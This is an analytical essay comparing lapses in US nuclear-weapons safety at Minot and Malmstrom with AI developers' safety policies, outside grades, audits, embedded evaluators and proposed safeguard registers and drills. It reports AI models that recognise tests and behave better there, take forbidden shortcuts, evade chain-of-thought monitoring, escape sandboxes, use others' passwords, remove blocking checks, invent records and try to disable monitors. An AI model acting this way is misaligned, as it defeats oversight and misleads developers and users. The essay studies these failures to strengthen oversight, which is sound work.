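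Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, call version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. It also credits Anthropic for admitting this openly, which it considers better than quietly changing the policy just before a release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

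Anthropic's change differs from the ones at Minot because the company's leaders made it deliberately and published their reasons, so critics could object. At Minot, nobody above the wing had weighed the time saved against the risk, and nobody outside knew about the changes. But Anthropic did not need anyone else's approval, whereas the Air Force cannot relax the one-in-a-billion limit on accidental detonation on its own, because the Department of Defense sets it.

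In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) see this as a break with how the United States came to regulate nuclear power. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept, whereas AI developers do both. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI and are hostile to much of the AI safety field, but their point about who sets the limit doesn't depend on that focus or that hostility.

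The old pledge also had a weakness, though. If crossing a threshold would stop a company's most valuable project, everyone who runs the test has a reason to hope that the model stays below it, and a vague threshold makes it easier to conclude that it has. Anthropic says that when it was unsure, it applied the stricter safeguards. That was manageable at level 3, but a pause would have been a far greater burden. Dropping the pledge removed the incentive to understate test results, but it also removed the protection that the pledge offered.

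The new goals create a milder temptation, because Anthropic both sets them and grades its own progress. It describes them as "ambitious, yet achievable", but a company that wants good grades may choose easier goals. One goal is to keep a central record of all its critical AI development work and have AI search it for worrying behaviour by staff or models, which could reveal decay in safety practices if the company carries it out. If Anthropic reports over several years that it has met every goal, readers would have reason to ask how hard the goals were.

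### Grades from outside

The best-known outside grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven independent experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

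| Company | Overall grade (out of 4.3) | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
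| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

Each of the top three companies was weakest in "existential safety", which means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed people, and strongest in information sharing.

The panel considered evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had been passing messages through the package store for three weeks, and Anthropic's models had been reaching real systems from outside tests since April. The panel gave both companies a C+ for risk assessment and ranked OpenAI first because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. It could not have known about failures that the companies had missed or not yet understood, and an index built this way will reliably find such failures only after somebody else has.

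The institute acknowledges much of this. It relies mainly on public information and on what companies choose to tell it, cannot check their claims independently, and "must assume official reports are truthful". It finds it hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. It does not assess how well developers protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and it warns that it may undervalue safety culture for the same reason. An indicator added in 2026 covers publicly reported incidents and how companies responded to them. This comes closer to measuring whether safeguards work, but a company that never looks for incidents would do well on it.

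NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral told the news agency AFP the framework did not suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and modify. Mistral had not answered the survey, so its low score may partly reflect missing answers. The index also counts whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute that grades the companies organised that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's position.

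Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was little more than half. For protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the company had published nothing that earned a point, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero and could rank below one that described mediocre security well.

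Outside tracking of AI developers can lapse too. The Future of Life Institute drew on AI Lab Watch, one person's website for comparing developers' safety work. By July 2026 nobody had updated the site since September 2025, so the institute's staff had to fill in the later research themselves.

These grades reward publishing, which is useful because outsiders can criticise only what they can read. But the easiest way to improve a grade is to write a better document. At present, no company loses the right to release a model because it got a C, so companies have no strong reason to deceive the graders. If insurers, investors or governments began to use the grades for decisions worth billions, Goodhart's law suggests that the same documents would become less reliable evidence.

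### Models that recognise a test

Tests of the models themselves do not depend on what a company writes, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness is a little like the 72 hours' notice that Air Force units got before a "no-notice" inspection, except that nobody has to give the notice. The model can infer that it is in a test from clues such as an implausible company name, a file that is too tempting or a tool that returns inconsistent answers.

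In September 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study with OpenAI. During one experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model's chain of thought mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the researchers were not training it to spot tests.

Later figures are higher, though they come from a different test and cannot be compared directly with those of 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises work in which six OpenAI models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and wrongly said so in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought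 monitoring in some tests. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

These figures all count cases where a model's output mentions being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. A developer could lower its figure by training the model not to mention tests, but the model would be just as aware of them and its awareness would be harder to detect.

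A model that recognises tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Its testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next model misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 98% of tests, they will measure 0.2%. The developer could report a tenfold improvement in good faith, even though the new model is only better at recognising tests.

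Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the model on a task that left a forbidden shortcut within reach. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed the behaviour of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it.

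Across all the traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw in its scoring, the model exploited the flaw. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the experiment with the added line used only one trap. If the result holds, though, the model behaves better where a test is easy to recognise and about as badly as its rivals elsewhere. The Minot crews could likewise have behaved better on inspection days than on ordinary ones.

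Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain this result. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it passed 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, it passed 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for the attack. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but that its score rose substantially when they told it the right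 purpose and fell substantially when they told it the wrong one. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

A developer doesn't know beforehand whether the test will overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models which did better in this test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores still helped to rank them. But the scores were a poor guide to how often any one model would misbehave.

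OpenAI is also trying other methods. It replays real conversations, with the users' identities removed, and has different models continue them, though a model can still notice when a simulated tool gives an inconsistent answer. It also uses "auditor agents", AI systems that keep changing a scenario until the model under study misbehaves. These have caught models using other people's passwords, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI expects a scenario that fools one generation of models to look artificial to the next, so the work is never finished and, like a warhead store, needs someone responsible for it.

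### Audits that the law will require

Several American states have begun to regulate the largest developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fines are for failing to file required reports or making false statements. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million about every half hour, so the embarrassment would hurt it more than the fine.

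These laws make lying riskier, which matters because outside graders have to rely on what companies tell them. But a developer that honestly describes a filter and believes it works has not made a false statement in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's earlier account of its weapons filters was probably of this kind.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. An outside auditor who comes every year can at least compare a developer's policy with what its staff do. But a developer that knows roughly when the auditor is due can prepare hard and then relax, as Air Force units did, unless the auditor may also ask to see something without notice. If developers hire and pay their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, a strict auditor also risks losing the work.

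California has a registry of AI auditors. A registry lets the public see who does this work, and could keep out the worst firms if the state polices it. It does not determine which auditor visits which company.

In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It goes further than the state laws in that the companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but it is much weaker in that it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies choose the auditors, and a bad result carries no penalty beyond publicity.

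### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But Reuters reported that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

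Anthropic moved first, and since October it has given six people from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the hidden text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

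Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic still decides whom to invite, and experts told Reuters that this was a concern at both companies.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and from passages quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

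| Organisation | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
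| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

These outside assessments are useful. Transluce will check OpenAI's own tests, much as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency watched the services' own nuclear inspectors. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

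Critics object mostly to the rules about contact with employees. OpenAI approves in advance which of its employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

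*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised employee-like access.

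The Air Force's history supports Von Arx, because the 2014 reviews relied on interviews and brought out problems that everyone in the field knew about but nobody had reported to the leadership. An assessor who can speak only to approved employees is less likely to hear about such problems. Even approved employees may say little, now that OpenAI has fired the three researchers over alleged leaks to an outside safety organisation.

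The newsletter's more basic objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo will look for signs that models have tried to subvert their controls, and METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, so either may find a broken safeguard. But nobody is assigned to check whether staff paused a test within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

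A bad result could do a developer considerable harm. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, when the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The attorney general may be right on the facts, but any incident a company records could now be used as evidence against it, so a company can reduce what it has to hand over by searching less.

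### Where the Malmstrom pattern could return

At Malmstrom the tests measured something narrow, careers depended on the scores, and officers could get the answers in advance. The closest parallel at AI developers is the use of models' test scores to justify a release. A release can be worth billions of dollars, the test covers a small part of what the model will do, and the model can often tell that it is being tested. Missile officers deliberately sent each other answers, and some of them knew that they were cheating, but a developer can end up with false scores even when everyone involved is honest. This happens if the developer keeps using a test after its models have learned to recognise it and accepts the higher scores as real improvement.

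Annual audits could develop the same fault if passing becomes the goal. The danger is greater when penalties are large, visits are predictable, and documents are given a lot of weight. How the auditor chooses what to examine also makes a large difference. Suppose a developer runs 100 internal systems, a required monitor is switched off on 10 of them, and the auditor examines five. If the auditor picks the five at random on the day, there is about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the developer picks them, the chance may be zero, even without dishonesty, because people naturally show visitors the systems they know best.

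OpenAI's arrangement with its four assessors has a different weakness. The assessors don't give a pass or fail grade, so there is little to game, but the company agreed beforehand which run and which claims they would examine. A safeguard that had lapsed elsewhere could stay lapsed, as the checks at Minot did while inspectors looked at other things.

METR's position at Anthropic is the least like Malmstrom. Its staff are there every day, can follow a question from one system to another, and publish written findings instead of a score that the company could try to raise. But Anthropic invited them and can presumably decline to renew the invitation. The arrangement's value will be clearer after METR has published something that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

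## What the cases share, where they differ, and which practices follow

AI developers could share all four causes that the Air Force inquiries named, but the evidence that they do is uneven. In the table, "documented" means an inquiry or the organisation itself reported the cause. "Partly documented" means the cause affected only some of the work or some of the years, or the evidence is indirect. "Absent" means the evidence suggests the cause was not present, and "unknown" means nobody has published enough to tell. The Navy's column covers 1992 to 2014.

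| Cause | Minot, 2007 | After Strategic Air Command | Malmstrom, 2013-2014 | The Navy's programmes | OpenAI's safety teams and posts | AI safeguards in 2026 | Policies, grades and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prestige | Partly documented | Documented | Documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards rarely exercised | Documented | Documented | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Documented | Partly documented |
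| No owner | Documented | Documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented |
| Demands for perfect scores | Absent | Partly documented | Documented | Partly documented | Unknown | Unknown | Partly documented |

A lack of exercise is the only cause with firm evidence in both a military case and an AI case, so the comparison is strongest on that point. But exercise alone was not enough at Malmstrom. The missile force spent much of 2013 on inspections and rehearsals, yet its leaders were still relying on false exam scores.

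Malmstrom is the only case with firm evidence that demands for perfect scores contributed to the decline in safety practices. Nobody has shown that staff at an AI developer faked results to please a manager, so for AI this cause is mostly a prediction.

Low prestige may matter less than the inquiries thought. In 1998 a task force found the same pessimism about nuclear careers in the Navy as in the Air Force, yet the submarine force kept up its standards much better than the Air Force did.

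The seven cases are not independent, because the Minot crews worked under the commands in the next column and OpenAI appears in all three AI columns.

### Objections to the comparison

AI development is growing, whereas the Air Force's nuclear mission was shrinking, so AI developers have less reason to fear losing money and talent. The Air Force's budget for strategic forces fell steeply after 1990. OpenAI, by contrast, could accept safety monitoring that raised the computing power needed during development by 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

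But growth can also weaken a check, even when nobody cuts the team. If a developer's training environments triple every year while its reviewers double, after three years it has 27 times as many environments and 8 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer has more than three times as much to check. Anthropic's reviews of training environments came under this kind of strain.

AI safeguards may also fail because the models change, even if people stay attentive. OpenAI described an example in July 2026. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but a new model, built to work on a goal for long periods, often looked for ways to act outside it. It did this, for instance, in an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

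More careful staff could not have made the old sandbox strong enough for the new model. The objection is correct for failures like this, and it affects how often a developer should test. A developer that trains a new model every three months and tests its sandbox once a year leaves the sandbox untested against three out of four models. But changing models do not explain why Anthropic's weapons filters never ran on contractors' chats or why graders could read the chain of thought, because those safeguards would have failed with any model.

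Unlike the Air Force, developers also have competitors and investors. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if a rival is close behind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth first. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

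Pressure to hurry can also arise without a competitor. In *Reflections on safety*, a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards recalls how NASA came to launch Challenger in 1986. The booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching in the cold, but NASA wanted a rapid schedule to justify the shuttle's cost and pushed until the company's managers agreed. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

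Competition probably makes the pressure worse. It also means a developer that spends more than its rivals on safeguards bears the extra cost alone, which is a reason to prefer cheap practices.

Several AI practices are too new to have decayed. OpenAI, for example, announced Control Room, its system for tracking and stopping research jobs, only in November 2026. For such safeguards, the military cases can only suggest what may happen later and how soon. The Navy found complacency in SUBSAFE after about twenty years, but Anthropic's reviews were under strain after about one year. The people who designed a new safeguard are usually still there to write down what a proper check involves, something the bomber crews were confused about by 2007.

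Most of these cases also came to attention because something failed, which can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause. Suppose that 80 of 100 organisations have a safeguard without an owner, and that one organisation in ten has a serious failure whether or not its safeguards have owners. Ten will fail, and about eight of those will have a safeguard without an owner. An investigator who studied only the ten failures would probably mistake the missing owners for the cause.

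Some comparisons within the cases are less open to this problem. Barksdale's convoy crew probably shared the Minot crews' false belief, but found the warheads because it looked. Under the same budget pressures, the Navy maintained the missiles that had a strong owner and neglected the nuclear Tomahawk, which lacked one. These comparisons support the proposed mechanisms but do not show how much each one contributes. A developer should therefore start with practices that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, before trying a large reorganisation.

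### Routines and rituals

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, doubts that checklists and drills can sustain a safety culture at AI developers, because these practices address present dangers and most AI risks are rare or lie in the future. He adds that people need to agree on what the risks are, and in AI they generally do not. AI researchers also took many of their habits from universities, where few people worry about harm from their work. Manheim would look for future risks through risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people try to break a system.

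Events have weakened part of this argument. Agents that break out of a sandbox are already a danger, and staff can count the attempts and rehearse a response. Strategic Air Command is also a counterexample, because its crews kept up demanding routines for decades to prepare for a war that never came.

Manheim's argument is stronger for dangers that nobody can rehearse in full. For example, a developer can test only parts of its defence against a model that deceives it throughout training. The bomber crews' routines also decayed once their leaders turned to other work, as Manheim might have predicted.

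Other sceptics expect practices copied from high-reliability industries, such as aviation, to turn into ritual. They think this normally happens when a practice is very expensive, does not fit the work, or gives people no way to simulate a failure. Staff skip a step, nothing bad happens, and skipping it gradually becomes normal. They think checklists work in aviation because people understand aircraft well, which is not true of AI research. But they think open reporting of mistakes would carry over.

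There is some evidence for this worry among AI engineers. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer staff. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries, warns against treating safety culture as something a company can install. Culture affects which precautions staff consider possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry them out.

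*Reflections on safety* is more hopeful and recommends SUBSAFE as a model for AI developers. OpenAI was more cautious in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. It called for safety documentation before any major training run of a certain kind continues, ideally a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. But OpenAI conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

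The sceptics' conditions help AI organisations choose which practices to copy. Planting faults is harder to turn into a ritual than filling in forms, because the manager who planted a fault will know if staff miss it. Developers can also simulate many failures more easily than an air base can, because they can run a copy of an agent against a copy of its sandbox every night.

### Seven practices

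| Practice | How it works | Supporting case | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner with a protected budget | One person answers for a safeguard and can pay to repair it | The Navy's missile organisation compared with its neglected Tomahawk | A senior post, plus money and computing power that nobody can move to a late product | The owner has another large job or leaves within months |
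| A dated register of when each safeguard last operated | A gap appears as an old or missing date | Anthropic's weapons filters, which missed contractors for nearly a year | A few days to set up, then some hours per test | Staff record tests that could not have failed |
| Unannounced drills and planted faults | Staff practise on rare events, and managers learn who notices them | Threat image projection at airports | Staff time and interrupted work | Staff learn to spot fakes, or take a real alarm for a drill |
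| Pass-fail thresholds | Scores above the threshold earn nothing, so people have less reason to fake them | Malmstrom's exams | Managers lose a way to rank people | Weak performers still want to cheat, and managers may lower the threshold |
| Reporting without punishment | People admit mistakes while these are small | Problems that everyone in the nuclear force knew about and nobody had reported upwards | Some careless people escape blame | Staff fear dismissal or lawsuits anyway |
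| Promotion for upkeep | Able people stay in maintenance work | Lower promotion rates for navigators with nuclear experience | Fewer promotions for other work | Managers count completed tests, so staff choose easy ones |
| Review before anyone simplifies a safeguard | Someone outside the team weighs the time saved against the risk | The custody signature that the Air Force dropped for bomber weapons | Slower changes, including useful ones | Reviewers approve everything, or staff skip the check without changing the rule |

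### What developers already do

OpenAI has gone furthest with planted faults. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they should not be able to reach. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI has also tested its monitoring on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable the monitors.

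These exercises test software, but no developer appears to have published results from an unannounced drill of the staff who receive the alerts, or of the whole sequence from alarm to shutdown. Such a drill might have revealed a fault that OpenAI reported after the Hugging Face attack. A model in training had got round its internet restrictions, and the monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. David Robinson, the former head of OpenAI's safety reports, described this in his essay for The Atlantic, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

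OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the closest thing to a register, a system of the same name that covers every research job that draws output from a model. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output for it stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

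Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that every research job involving agents must have an approved safety case. Control Room tracks jobs, but a developer also needs to know when each safeguard last worked. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

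Control Room's design also reduces the number of people who could weaken its stopping mechanism by mistake. OpenAI put the mechanism in the software that runs the models, because its researchers' own code is scattered and changes too often to hold a critical protection, as Raj reported.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that named leaders, including the head of safety systems, can propose changes to another of OpenAI's safety documents, and that the company formally assesses it at least once a year. These rules cover the wording of a policy, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether an engineer who narrows a filter needs anyone's approval.

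It is also unclear who owns individual safeguards. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that high-reliability organisations share safety duties widely but make clear who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies who decides on the safeguards for a release, but not who keeps a particular filter working afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to a single owner. Neither company appears to have published a protected budget for maintaining safeguards.

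OpenAI has moved towards pass-fail thresholds in one area. The company's September guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require developers to score well on independent assessments of safety culture, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear facilities. Given what happened at Malmstrom, a minimum standard looks safer than a contest for the highest score. Anthropic has given the example, reported by Kumari, of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but the score would mean little because someone in distress may need sympathy and guidance towards help.

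In his essay, Robinson was asking for a reliable organisation, which does not require the perfect staff that the Air Force demanded. He wrote that AI developers needed "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, but he also wanted layers of protection against human error.

The evidence on reporting comes mostly from published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers and gave eight of them 10% or less on one measure of risk culture. Commitments to let staff speak up varied widely, and those of Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, were arguably the strongest.

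A promise never to punish anyone would be a mistake. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends a "just culture", which balances learning from accidents with holding people accountable. It cites Boeing as a warning that a company can make irresponsible choices even in an industry known for safety. A developer also needs to settle in advance what staff may tell outside assessors. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired shows how hard it is to settle this after an incident.

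No developer appears to have published how it promotes people who maintain safeguards. Some AI engineers interviewed in 2022 described bonuses for documenting hazards that later came to light. These bonuses reward foresight that the company can verify, but they pay nothing to someone whose maintenance prevented a hazard from appearing.

### A register and drills at a 500-person developer

Suppose a developer has 500 staff, trains a new model every three months and depends on 40 safeguards. All the numbers in this example are invented. It appoints one full-time owner of the register, who reports to someone not responsible for release dates. Each safeguard also has its own owner, and the two of them agree on a test that the safeguard could fail. Four entries on 15 May, six weeks after the newest model arrived, might look like this:

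| Safeguard | Owner | Test that counts | Last test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for hacking tests | Head of research computing | The newest model spends a day trying to reach a server that the developer controls | 20 February | Held, against the previous model |
| Filter for questions about weapons | Head of misuse prevention | Someone sends a harmless request that should trigger it from every type of account | 3 April | Missed contractors' accounts |
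| Rule that graders cannot read the chain of thought | Head of training software | A program changes only the reasoning in finished episodes and scores them again | 14 May | Scores did not change |
| Staff stop a run after a serious alert | Head of security | The register's owner triggers a false alert about a harmless run | Never | None |

The filter has an obvious fault that somebody can repair. The sandbox and the staff's response have no recorded failures, but they may be more worrying because nobody knows whether either works now.

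The developer tests 10 of the 40 safeguards on every new model, because a more capable model might defeat them. It tests the other 30 twice a year. With four new models a year, that makes 100 tests, or about two a week.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| The register's owner | 1,800 |
| 100 tests at 12 hours each | 1,200 |
| 20 repairs at 40 hours each, if one test in five fails | 800 |
| 8 unannounced drills, each taking 10 people 4 hours | 320 |
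| Total | 4,120 |

If 500 staff each work 1,800 hours a year, the register and drills would take less than half of one percent of their combined 900,000 hours. The developer would also need computing power for the escape attempts, and some runs would pause during drills.

The register's owner picks the drill dates at random and tells only one senior security manager, who can call the drill off if a real attack begins. The staff on call see an alert that looks genuine and have to stop the run. They learn it was a drill only after they stop the run or the time limit passes.

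Eight drills can show that staff respond unreliably, but not that they respond very reliably. If staff respond properly 70% of the time, there is about a 94% chance that at least one drill will go wrong. If they respond properly 95% of the time, there is about a 66% chance that all eight will go well. To be reasonably confident that staff respond properly at least 95% of the time, the developer would need 59 drills in a row without a failure.

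More drills bring a risk of alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because they get so many. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of this effect. If the developer has eight real serious alerts a year and eight drills, anyone who assumes that an alert is a drill will be right half the time. At 59 drills, they would be right 88% of the time. Staff should therefore treat every alert as real and stop the run before finding out whether it is a drill. This works only if managers never complain about the time lost to a drill.

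Managers also have to accept bad results. If they insist on a register with no failures, safeguard owners will choose tests that their safeguards are sure to pass. Failed tests should therefore lead to repairs and stay out of performance reviews, although an owner who hides a failure should be held accountable. Even if only 3% of tests normally fail, the chance that all 100 tests in a year will pass is about 5%, so after a perfect year the register's owner should make the tests harder.
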